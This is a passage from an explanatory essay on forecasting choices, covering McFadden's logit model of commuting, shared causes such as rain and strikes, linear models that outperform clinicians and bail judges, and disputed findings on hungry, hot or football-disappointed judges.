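Suppose a commuter can drive to work in 30 minutes for $5 or take the train in 50 minutes for $4. The analyst has estimated from other people's choices that each minute lowers utility by 0.08 and each dollar by 0.2. The observed part of her utility is then −0.08 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = −3.4 for the car and −0.08 × 50 − 0.2 × 4 = −4.8 for the train. If nothing else mattered, she would always drive. She takes the train only if its unobserved advantage, ε for the train minus ε for the car, is more than 1.4. She might, for example, like to read on the way or have an unreliable car.

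To get a probability, the analyst has to assume something about how ε varies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, sets out McFadden's choice, which was to treat the ε of each option as an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). If the train's ε happens to be x, the car loses whenever its own ε is below x − 1.4, which has probability exp(−e^1.4 · e^−x). Averaging this over all the values that the train's ε can take, each weighted by its density e^−x · exp(−e^−x), gives

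P(train) = ∫ e^−x · exp(−(1 + e^1.4) · e^−x) dx = 1 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 0.20.

(Substituting w for e^−x makes the integral easy.) With any number of options, the same steps lead to the logit formula,

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j),

which for two options has the same shape as the formula for choices between slot machines. If the railway cuts the train journey by ten minutes, this commuter's probability of taking it rises from 20% to 35%, and a cut of twenty minutes would raise it to 55%.

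The Gumbel distribution is attractive because it gives the integral a simple answer, but nothing known about commuters requires it. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains that a more flexible model based on normal distributions was impractical at the time for choices among more than four options.

For a new railway, the riskier assumption is that the ε values of different options are independent. Suppose a commuter drives with probability 75% and takes the bus with probability 25%, and a new train has the same V as the bus. The logit formula keeps the ratio of car to bus at three to one, so it predicts 60% for the car and 20% each for the bus and the train. But if she avoids the bus because she wants her own car at lunchtime, she will avoid the train for the same reason. The train's share would then come almost entirely from the bus, leaving the car at about 75% and the other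 two at about 12.5% each. McFadden's example is a choice between a pony and a bicycle, to which someone adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes later models, several of them McFadden's, that allow similar options to share part of their ε. In the lecture, McFadden calls his team's treatment of substitution between modes far inferior to modern methods, which may help explain the error about the bus.

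### Whose randomness it is

The 20% in the first example could mean that this commuter takes the train one day in five. It could also mean that one in five commuters with the same times and costs always takes it, and the analyst can't tell which ones.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose 1927 work was one of McFadden's starting points, attributed the randomness to the person. In his model, people perceive each option with a random error, so someone may rank the same two options differently on different occasions. McFadden treated the choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst fails to observe. The survey may omit a feature of the journey, such as crowding, or a taste, such as a dislike of driving in the dark. It may also record travel times wrongly, or use a stand-in for what it cannot measure, such as income for how much people value their time.

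When each person chooses only once, it makes no difference which view is right. McFadden points out that a model in which one person draws a new utility function on every occasion is formally equivalent to one in which the analyst draws people at random from a population with fixed but differing utility functions. Economists could therefore use Thurstone's mathematics without giving up the idea that people have consistent preferences.

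We can tell the two readings apart by observing each commuter's choices over several days. The table shows a five-day week for 10,000 commuters, first if each decides afresh every morning with a 20% chance of taking the train, and then if the same fifth of them always take it.

| | Everyone decides afresh | A fixed fifth always ride |
|---|---|---|
| Riders on an average day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Monday's riders who ride again on Tuesday | 400 | 2,000 |
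| People who ride at least once in the week | 6,723 | 2,000 |
| People who ride on all five days | 3 | 2,000 |

A railway can plan the number of carriages without knowing which column is closer to the truth, but it needs to know this to set the price of a weekly pass. The BART results include only one choice per commuter after the opening, so they are consistent with both columns.

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which people chose between every pair of 20 consumer goods twice. They changed their choice in 9.3% of the repeated pairs. This suggests that most of what an analyst couldn't predict from the goods alone was probably stable taste, and the rest was real inconsistency. Commuters may be more consistent than this, because they have habits and parking permits, or less consistent, because their circumstances vary more between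 two mornings than between two moments in a laboratory.

Economists who accept that the same person may choose differently on different occasions disagree about why. In random preference models, the person's tastes change, and each choice fits their tastes at the time. In models named after Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century researcher of perception, tastes stay fixed but the person misjudges the options. A train that was slower, more expensive and worse in every other way would attract nobody under the first theory and a few people under the second. The second theory also predicts that people will switch most often between options that are close in value. Webb and colleagues cite a study by Agranov and Ortoleva in which most participants were inconsistent when choosing repeatedly between lotteries, but their switches had no statistically significant relation to how close the lotteries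 were in estimated value.

An analyst could try to observe the missing part directly with brain scans. In the experiment with consumer goods, researchers had scanned people's brains while they looked at the items one at a time. Predicting that a person would choose the item that had produced more activity in selected regions was right for 56% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Webb and colleagues found a large measurement error in the scans. Even after they improved the method, the scans predicted these choices barely as well as ratings of price and quality, although combining the two worked better than using either alone. A railway would surely get more for its money by asking commuters about car ownership.

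### Why the railway can ignore moods

If each commuter independently takes the train with probability 0.2, the standard deviation of one commuter's choice, counted as 1 or 0, is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The standard deviation of the share of n commuters who take the train is 0.4/√n, or 0.004 for 10,000 commuters. The railway should then expect 2,000 riders, give or take about 40.

Now suppose that mood matters a good deal. A commuter feels sociable on half of all mornings and takes the train with probability 30% on those days and 10% on the others. Moods vary independently from person to person. If the railway learned every commuter's mood each morning, it could reduce the standard deviation of its forecast from 40 riders to about 39. But it would have to question 10,000 people every day, and no decision about trains depends on one rider. The information is practically worthless to the railway,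 whether or not mood is the true cause of the variation.

The 20% already averages over good and bad moods, so the railway can leave moods out only if the unobserved part of utility varies about as much in the new setting as it did in the data. That assumption is doubtful. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a 2002 review by Louviere and colleagues, concludes that this variance is unlikely to be the same between people, within one person, or across times and places. It also warns that the unobserved part probably depends on the recorded features. For instance, a long journey with two changes may leave more room for unrecorded annoyances than a short one.

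The amount of this variation affects the forecast as well as its margin of error. If σ is the inverse of the decision noise in the slot-machine model, the commuter's probability of taking the train is 1 / (1 + exp(1.4σ)), which is 20% at σ = 1. If ε varies twice as widely, σ falls to 0.5 and the probability rises to 33%, although the commuter dislikes losing time and money as much as before. A planner who overlooks this when applying a model of commuters with rigid routines to students with irregular ones could make a large error in the total, and would not discover it by surveying more students about their travel times.

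The same formula also makes it hard to infer tastes from choices. Because σ always multiplies V, a group that chooses erratically looks like a group that doesn't mind long journeys. Louviere and colleagues therefore urge caution about claims that a model estimates how preferences vary across a population, since differences in taste are only one component of the unobserved variation.

### Rain, strikes and other shared causes

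Individual variation averages out only if the commuters' reasons are unrelated. When it rains, it rains on all of them. Suppose one day in five is wet, and each commuter takes the train with probability 28% on wet days and 18% on dry ones. The average is still 20%. If p is the probability on a given day, the variance of the share among n commuters is

Var(share) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / n.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first, Var(p), stays at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0016, so the standard deviation can never fall below 0.04.

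| Commuters | Standard deviation of the share, all independent | With rain as a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.040 |

With 10,000 commuters, the railway's typical error is now about 400 riders instead of 40. Rain accounts for 99% of the variation in the total number of riders, and the moods of all 10,000 people together account for less than 0.1%. Rain would still look like a minor cause in a study of a single commuter, where it accounts for 1% of the variation in her choices, compared with 6% for mood. Rain is also far easier to include, since the railway needs one weather forecast rather than 10,000 answers about mood.

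Moods can also be a shared cause. If a public holiday is coming and half the city is in high spirits, the effects of those moods on travel will add up, just as the effects of rain do. The railway needs to consider whether commuters share a cause, regardless of whether it is psychological.

Strikes are harder to handle because they are rare. Suppose a bus strike raises the train's share to 45% for a day. The railway would have 4,500 riders, more than 60 standard deviations above the number it expected from independent commuters. A few years of ordinary records might contain no strike at all, so the railway could not use them to estimate the size of the effect. It would do better to make a separate forecast for strike days than to widen its margin for every day.

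An error in the forecaster's model is also a shared cause, as it was when the gym misjudged a new member's rate. In McFadden's test, chance differences between 631 independent commuters would have moved the BART share by at most about 1 percentage point, while imprecise parameters gave a standard error of 2.5 points. Across all Bay Area commuters, the error from chance differences would almost disappear, but the error from imprecise parameters would stay the same size. Surveying more people before the opening could have reduced the parameter error, but no survey in 1973 could have done much to reduce the uncertainty from later changes that affected everyone. ACCESS Magazine reports that BART carried about 313,000 one-way trips each weekday thirty years after it opened, and attributes the growth to a 34% increase in the district's population, new lines, worsening traffic and the maturing of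 the system.

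## Linear models of clinicians that diagnose better than the clinicians

A psychologist's mood can affect her diagnoses. A railway can ignore its passengers' moods because they average out over thousands of people, but a patient usually gets only one diagnosis, so she can't rely on averaging. The psychologist is both the forecaster and the person whose behaviour varies, and the variation makes her forecasts worse. One remedy is to fit an equation to her past judgements and use the equation to make the diagnosis.

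### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tried this with judgements that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The judgements covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, in roughly equal numbers. The psychologists rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire.

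For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. The regression gives each score a weight, and the weighted sum of a patient's scores is a forecast of how that psychologist would rate the patient. Goldberg then treated this forecast as a diagnosis and compared its validity with that of the psychologist's own ratings. Validity is the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses, which is 0 for useless ratings and 1 for perfect ones.

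The average psychologist had a validity of 0.28, and the average model had 0.31. Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than their models, and the other four beat their models by 0.01 at most. The result largely held when Goldberg fitted the models to some of the profiles and tested them on the rest. With only 86 profiles for fitting, the model still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

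Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions sometimes lead clinicians to rate the same profile differently, whereas the equation always gives it the same rating.

The improvement was small, with R² rising from about 0.08 to 0.10. All 29 psychologists judged the same patients, so the study is weaker evidence than 29 separate experiments would be. The results also varied between hospitals. In one group of 200 patients, every model was more accurate than its psychologist, but in another group of 181, the average psychologist was ahead by 0.07.

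Goldberg intended the method for places where nobody reliably learns the outcomes, such as a suicide prevention centre whose callers often don't ring again. Where outcomes are known, a forecaster can do better by predicting them directly than by modelling the clinician. A formula that added three MMPI scores and subtracted two others had a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

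### The lens model equation

Goldberg analysed the comparison with an equation from the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats the judgement and the outcome as two functions of the same features:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

The terms are all correlations:

- r is the clinician's validity, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear forecast of them from the features. It measures how predictable the patients are.
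- Rs is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and the best linear forecast of those judgements. It measures how predictable the clinician is.
- G is the correlation between the two linear forecasts, and shows how well the clinician's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are the parts of the outcomes and the judgements that the linear forecasts miss.

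We can derive the equation by scaling the outcomes and the judgements to a variance of 1 and splitting each into its linear forecast and its residual. The standard deviations are Re and Rs for the forecasts, and √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²) for the residuals. Residuals from a linear regression are uncorrelated with the features, so neither residual is correlated with either forecast. The correlation between outcomes and judgements is therefore the covariance of the two forecasts plus the covariance of the two residuals, which are the two terms of the equation. A model of the clinician keeps only the linear part of her judgements, so its validity is G·Re.

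Suppose Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and G is 0.9. The model's validity is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is 0.1, the clinician's validity is 0.504 + 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.55, so the model is better. If C is 0.4, her validity is about 0.68 and she is better, because her departures from the linear rule reflect a good deal of knowledge about the patients that the model lacks. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.29.

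For Goldberg's psychologists, C averaged only 0.08. Departing from their own linear rules lowered their validity by about 0.07, and the knowledge in those departures offset about 0.05 of that loss.

A psychologist who perfectly follows a complicated rule, such as reading one score differently when another is high, will still have an Rs below 1, so "consistency", as researchers often call Rs, can be a misleading name. Only asking her to rate the same profiles again would distinguish such a rule from carelessness, as the repeated games did for slot-machine players.

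When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, the average had a validity of 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.33 of a linear model fitted to it. Averaging cancels out each psychologist's random errors but keeps any complicated rule they share, whereas a linear model removes both, so the difference is an indirect clue to how much shared rules add to validity. However, averaging requires 29 psychologists to read every profile.

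### Whether the clinician's weights matter

Goldberg's result seems to suggest that the model captures a clinician's expertise and leaves out her lapses. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing models of judges with models that had random weights. For each of five tasks, he and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 random models, choosing the sign of each weight so that the feature counted in the right direction and drawing its size at random. The table shows the average validity of each method.

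| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from the MMPI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
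| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better than both. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same features tend to be similar. If two features are uncorrelated, a sum that counts the first twice has a correlation of 0.80 with a sum that counts the second twice. A model therefore seems to outperform its judge mostly by applying any sensible weights the same way every time.

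People still have to decide which features to record and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' codes predicted survival.

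*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used three datasets on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel instead combined the seven ratings using random positive weights, and checked the results against supervisors' ratings of the candidates' work. Using the same random weights for every candidate reliably gave better forecasts than the psychologists' overall ratings. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range produced by drawing new random weights for each candidate. Any adjustments the psychologists made for individual candidates did not visibly improve their forecasts.

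One apparent exception depended on how the models were built. Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms and linear models of the officers were right about 72%, a statistically significant difference. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers. The officers had outperformed the first models partly because those models could not fit a curve.

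### How large the advantage is

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the working paper, the average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models of them, and C averaged 0.05. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity as G·Re and did not test the models on new cases. They also assumed that C was zero in the many experiments that did not report it, so the true average of C may be higher.

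The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable and when judges were less consistent or less experienced. It was smaller when judges had to find out the values of the features themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 when the experimenters supplied the values, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had not recorded.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), Kaufmann and Wittmann considered only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which the judges received feedback. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in validity of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may be no more accurate than experts on average. A model may still be worth using because, as Goldberg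 points out, an expert who has supplied the judgements for it is free to do something else.

### Forecasting the verdict or the patient

Whether a clinician's mood is useful information depends on what someone wants to forecast. For the invented clinician with a C of 0.1, a linear model explains 64% of the variance in her ratings (0.8²). Suppose half of the remaining 36% comes from her mood, and that her mood is unrelated to her patients.

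A ward manager predicting how a clinician will rate the next patient can raise R² from 0.64 to 0.82 by finding out the clinician's mood. Knowing her mood helps even more in predicting the total number of patients she will admit that day, because it is a shared cause of all her decisions.

Removing the effect of a doctor's mood from her ratings makes them more useful for diagnosis. It reduces their variance from 1 to 0.82 without changing their covariance with the diagnoses, so their validity rises from 0.55 to 0.55/√0.82, or about 0.61. The linear model does this without anyone measuring her mood, because a single set of weights fitted to ratings from good and bad days averages over them. The model also removes her other departures from the linear rule, which raises the validity to 0.63.

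The calculation would be different if the psychologist's mood were partly a reaction to the patient. If she felt uneasy because something in the patient's manner alarmed her, her unease would be evidence about the patient, and removing it would lower the validity of her judgments.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly argued for formulas, Meehl gave the best-known argument for overruling one. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the records behind the formula may include none, yet anyone can recognise one and see that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. Goldberg's study could not test this argument, because the psychologists knew only the patients' scores, which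 also went into the models.

Overruling the formula helps only if people can tell a broken leg from a weaker reason. Suppose the formula gives each of 1,000 professors a forecast of 90%, and five of them have broken a leg. Someone who overrules the formula for those five prevents five errors. But suppose she also overrules it for 20 others because they look tired or have essays to mark, and these reasons make no difference. The formula would have been right about 18 of the 20, and she is right about two, so she loses 16 correct forecasts after gaining five. To break even, at least 44% of the people she overrules the formula for must have broken legs.

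The evidence suggests that people often overrule formulas for weak reasons. Meehl's book reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians and formulas. In several, the clinicians had extra information that should have let them spot broken legs, but the formulas did at least as well. But the higher C in tasks where judges gathered their own information suggests that some of what they noticed was useful. The average effect of such information can also hide a few cases where it was decisive.

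Dawes suggests that people may overestimate their ability to spot exceptions because they remember the striking cases in which someone defied a formula and forget the rest. He also reports that a veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using Goldberg's five-score formula because it made obvious errors. A formula with a validity of 0.44 will make many errors, some of them obvious, but judging by Goldberg's data, the clinicians the hospital had as an alternative would make more. Exceptions can also do harm that is easy to miss. A university that admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent has to reject someone with a higher score, and it may never have looked for that person's talents.

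### The predicted bail judge

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar method to judges in New York City who decide whether defendants will await trial at home or in jail. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to forecast this risk from defendants' records. In their simulations, releasing defendants based on the forecasts would have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates.

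They also trained a second model to forecast the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing the defendants whom this "predicted judge" was most likely to release gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. On average, whatever moved the judges away from their usual pattern made their decisions worse, whether it was mood, the weather, a recent break or a defendant's face. Knowing about these influences would still help a lawyer forecast today's ruling. However, a model trained on many judges also averages over the differences between them, as Goldberg's composite did, so its advantage may not come only from individual judges' inconsistency.

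Testing such models is harder with bail than with diagnosis, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. If judges jail people for good reasons that are missing from the records, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, who receive similar cases. They could then use the defendants released by lenient judges to test whether the algorithm would have picked additional people to jail better than the strict judges did.

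Later studies suggest that the results depend a good deal on the judge. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, but this leaves open how many of the others could usefully be replaced. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked the cases to overrule at random.

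The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They can apparently recognise a broken leg, since they seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. To identify such judges, a court would need to record every decision to overrule the algorithm and what happened afterwards, much as Dawes advised clinicians to keep records of their own predictions. The court could observe the relevant outcome directly only for defendants whom judges release against the algorithm's advice. For those whom judges jail against its advice, it would have to compare them with similar defendants whom other judges released.

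## Hunger, weather and the rulings of judges

If a model of bail judges' usual decisions does better than the judges, something must be making them depart from their usual pattern. Researchers have studied meal times, the weather and football results as possible causes. A forecaster could easily record all three, so they are a good test of whether passing influences are worth modelling.

### Parole rulings before and after a meal

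*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced Israeli judges made on 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the others wanted a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions.

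At the start of a session, judges granted about 65% of requests. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Over the whole day, the judges granted 36%. Almost half of the decisions that Danziger and colleagues counted as rejections were postponements.

The pattern can be attributed to the judges only if the cases they heard late in a session were as strong as those they heard early. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing which cases came next. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the judge, the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan.

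Danziger and colleagues suggest that making decisions tires judges, and that tired judges take the easy option of leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings seemed to require more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long. But the researchers did not measure the judges' tiredness, hunger or mood, and they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

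### Case order and session planning

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed that the order of cases was arbitrary. They obtained records of 12 more hearing days and interviewed people involved, including a judge. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time and those with one 35%, so the success rate would fall during a session even if the judge never tired.

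Legal representation cannot explain the whole decline, though. Even if a session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, whereas the observed rate fell from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues maintained in their *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011) that the data did not support the objections, and showed that the decline persisted after they allowed for representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

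Glöckner's own objection is that a judge who plans her time sensibly could produce the same graph. She might have a rough time limit for each session and avoid starting a case that looks long just before lunch. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases she puts off are more often ones she will grant. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, 46% of the unfavourable cases still fit into the session but only 12% of the favourable ones do. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, only about 13% of the cases that fit are favourable. The case she puts off then opens the next session, which raises the success rate at the start of that session. The simulated judge decides every case on its merits, yet her success rates fall about as steeply as those of the real judges.

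In the simulation, judges can tell roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about the next case beforehand, but Glöckner thinks the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might have given them enough of a clue. When he removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline disappeared. A much smaller decline, of roughly 15%, returned when he let successive rulings resemble each other slightly and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph.

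The size of the original effect has also made people suspicious. Glöckner calculates that the odds of success were 35 times higher at the start of a session than at the end. By contrast, when 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants tried to reproduce the kind of mental depletion that Danziger and colleagues had in mind, they found an effect close to zero. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, published in Nautilus, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect, and that psychologists should dismiss the finding for that reason alone. The size of the effect is a good reason to think that something other than tiredness contributed, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of tiredness.

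### More rulings from the same boards

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found a smaller decline in newly collected rulings from the same setting. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The team analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests, excluding those the judge had postponed. Judges granted 58% of the requests, with the success rate falling from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% late in it. After allowing for the facts in the case files, the researchers estimate that the rate fell by 1.38 percentage points for each case the judge had heard since the last break (standard error 0.32).

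Meier and colleagues compared prisoners heard early and late in a session on 12 characteristics. The only difference they found was that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had reported. They conclude from several checks, such as analysing prisoners with and without lawyers separately, that this does not explain the decline. They also tested some of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order of cases at random, which is hard to reconcile with what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews.

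Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison, by about 0.9 percentage points per case, which could mean that the cases were not comparable. They attribute the increase to the refusal of parole, and estimate that parole lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points. That is a very large effect when only 42% of all the prisoners returned, although the estimate is so imprecise that 13 points would also be compatible with the data. Perhaps the prisoners heard later were worse risks in ways that the files do not show, and the judges noticed. That would explain both trends without any tiredness. Meier and colleagues think this unlikely because the recorded facts hardly differ. The decline seems real, but its cause is still uncertain.

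### Temperature, football and the previous case

Researchers can avoid the problem of case order by studying an influence that nobody in the courtroom controls, such as the weather. Courts set most hearing dates long before anyone can forecast the temperature, so weak cases shouldn't be concentrated on hot days. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied 207,000 decisions by American immigration judges. They controlled for the judge, place and time so that they were not comparing lenient judges in cool cities with strict ones in hot cities. Favourable decisions were 6.55% less common when the day was 10°F warmer, even though the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings.

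The study assigned cases better but had other problems. *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (Spamann, 2022) reported errors in its code and data. Correcting them reduced the estimate by two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the period from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, favourable decisions were slightly more common on warm days. He also found no effect of temperature on sentencing by federal judges. *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (Heyes and Saberian, 2022) acknowledged errors but reported that the main estimates remained about as large as before and statistically significant. *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) largely agreed with Spamann. There is no obvious reason why heat would have swayed judges in 2000–2004 but not over the longer period, so a forecaster should probably assume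 that the effect is close to zero.

Football results also influence sentencing. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied juvenile court sentences in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012, using betting odds to identify games that the state's best-known college team had unexpectedly lost. In the week after such a loss, judges gave sentences around a month, or 6 to 7%, longer. Losses that the betting market had thought quite likely had no such effect, and neither did unexpected wins. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and nobody can schedule a case around an unexpected loss. The effect came mainly from judges who had studied at the team's university, which makes disappointment a more plausible explanation than, say, worse behaviour by defendants after a defeat. But unexpected losses are rare, so the estimate is based on few games.

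A judge's previous ruling may influence the next one too. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had accepted the previous one. Immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge generally takes them in the order they were filed. Similar cases may still arrive together, but that would make successive rulings more alike, not less. The researchers think judges expect good and bad cases to alternate more often than they do, as gamblers do when they believe red is due after a run of black. They could not rule out that an ordinary case looks weak after a strong one.

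The Israeli parole judges showed the opposite pattern. The more requests a judge had already granted that day, the more likely the judge was to grant the next one. The effect of time may also vary between courts. Meier and colleagues cite a study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to accept applicants they heard earlier in the day. A forecaster therefore cannot safely use an estimate from one court to predict rulings in another, and may need many thousands of local rulings to measure an effect of a few points.

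### What these influences add to a forecast

Suppose that 35% of applications succeed, and some cause raises the chance of success to 40% in half of the cases and lowers it to 30% in the other half. A forecaster who doesn't know which half a case is in does best by forecasting 35% every time, with an expected Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. If the forecaster does know, the expected score is 0.24 for the 40% cases and 0.21 for the 30% cases, which averages to 0.2250. The improvement is only 0.0025, or 1.1% of the original score.

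The improvement is so small because it is the square of the five-point effect (0.05² = 0.0025). In general, if p is the probability of success given the cause and p̄ is its average,

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The left side is the score without knowledge of the cause, and the first term on the right is the score with it. Knowing the cause therefore improves the score by the variance of p, which is the square of the typical amount by which the cause moves the probability.

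The table applies the formula to the published effects, taking each at face value. For the original parole study, it assumes that the success rate falls evenly from 65% to 5% and that a case is equally likely to come at any point in the session. For the follow-up study, it assumes that cases' positions in the session have a standard deviation of four. For temperature, it assumes a success rate of 35% and a standard deviation of 10°F. For the effect of the previous case, it assumes a judge who accepts half of all applicants, and uses the largest estimate.

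| Cause | Typical shift in probability | Score without it | Score with it | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5 points | 0.2275 | 0.2250 | 1.1% |
| Position in session, original study | 17 points | 0.2275 | 0.1975 | 13% |
| Position in session, follow-up | 5.5 points | 0.2436 | 0.2406 | 1.3% |
| Temperature, before the corrections | 2.3 points | 0.2275 | 0.2270 | 0.2% |
| Previous case | 1.7 points | 0.2500 | 0.2497 | 0.1% |

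Only the original parole study suggests that knowing the time of a hearing would help a forecaster much. The follow-up study's estimated effect on probability is about a third as large, but it would improve forecasts only about a tenth as much. Football results would help even less. If 5% of sentences fall in the week after an unexpected loss, those sentences are 7% longer, and the standard deviation of sentence length equals the average, then knowing the results gives an R² of about 0.0002.

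None of the smaller effects would change many yes-or-no predictions either. In the invented example, 30% and 40% are both below one half, so the better forecaster still predicts that every application will fail and is still right 65% of the time.

### Why an effect can be small for forecasting but matter for fairness

The number of people a cause affects is proportional to the size of the effect, while the improvement in the Brier score is proportional to its square. If the invented example had 10,000 applicants, 1,500 of the 5,000 unlucky ones would succeed, compared with 1,750 at the average rate. The cause would therefore prevent 250 of them from succeeding. An effect one fifth as large would still prevent 50 people from succeeding, but the improvement in the Brier score would be 25 times smaller, at 0.0001. A researcher who dismissed the cause because of its tiny R² would overlook those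 people.

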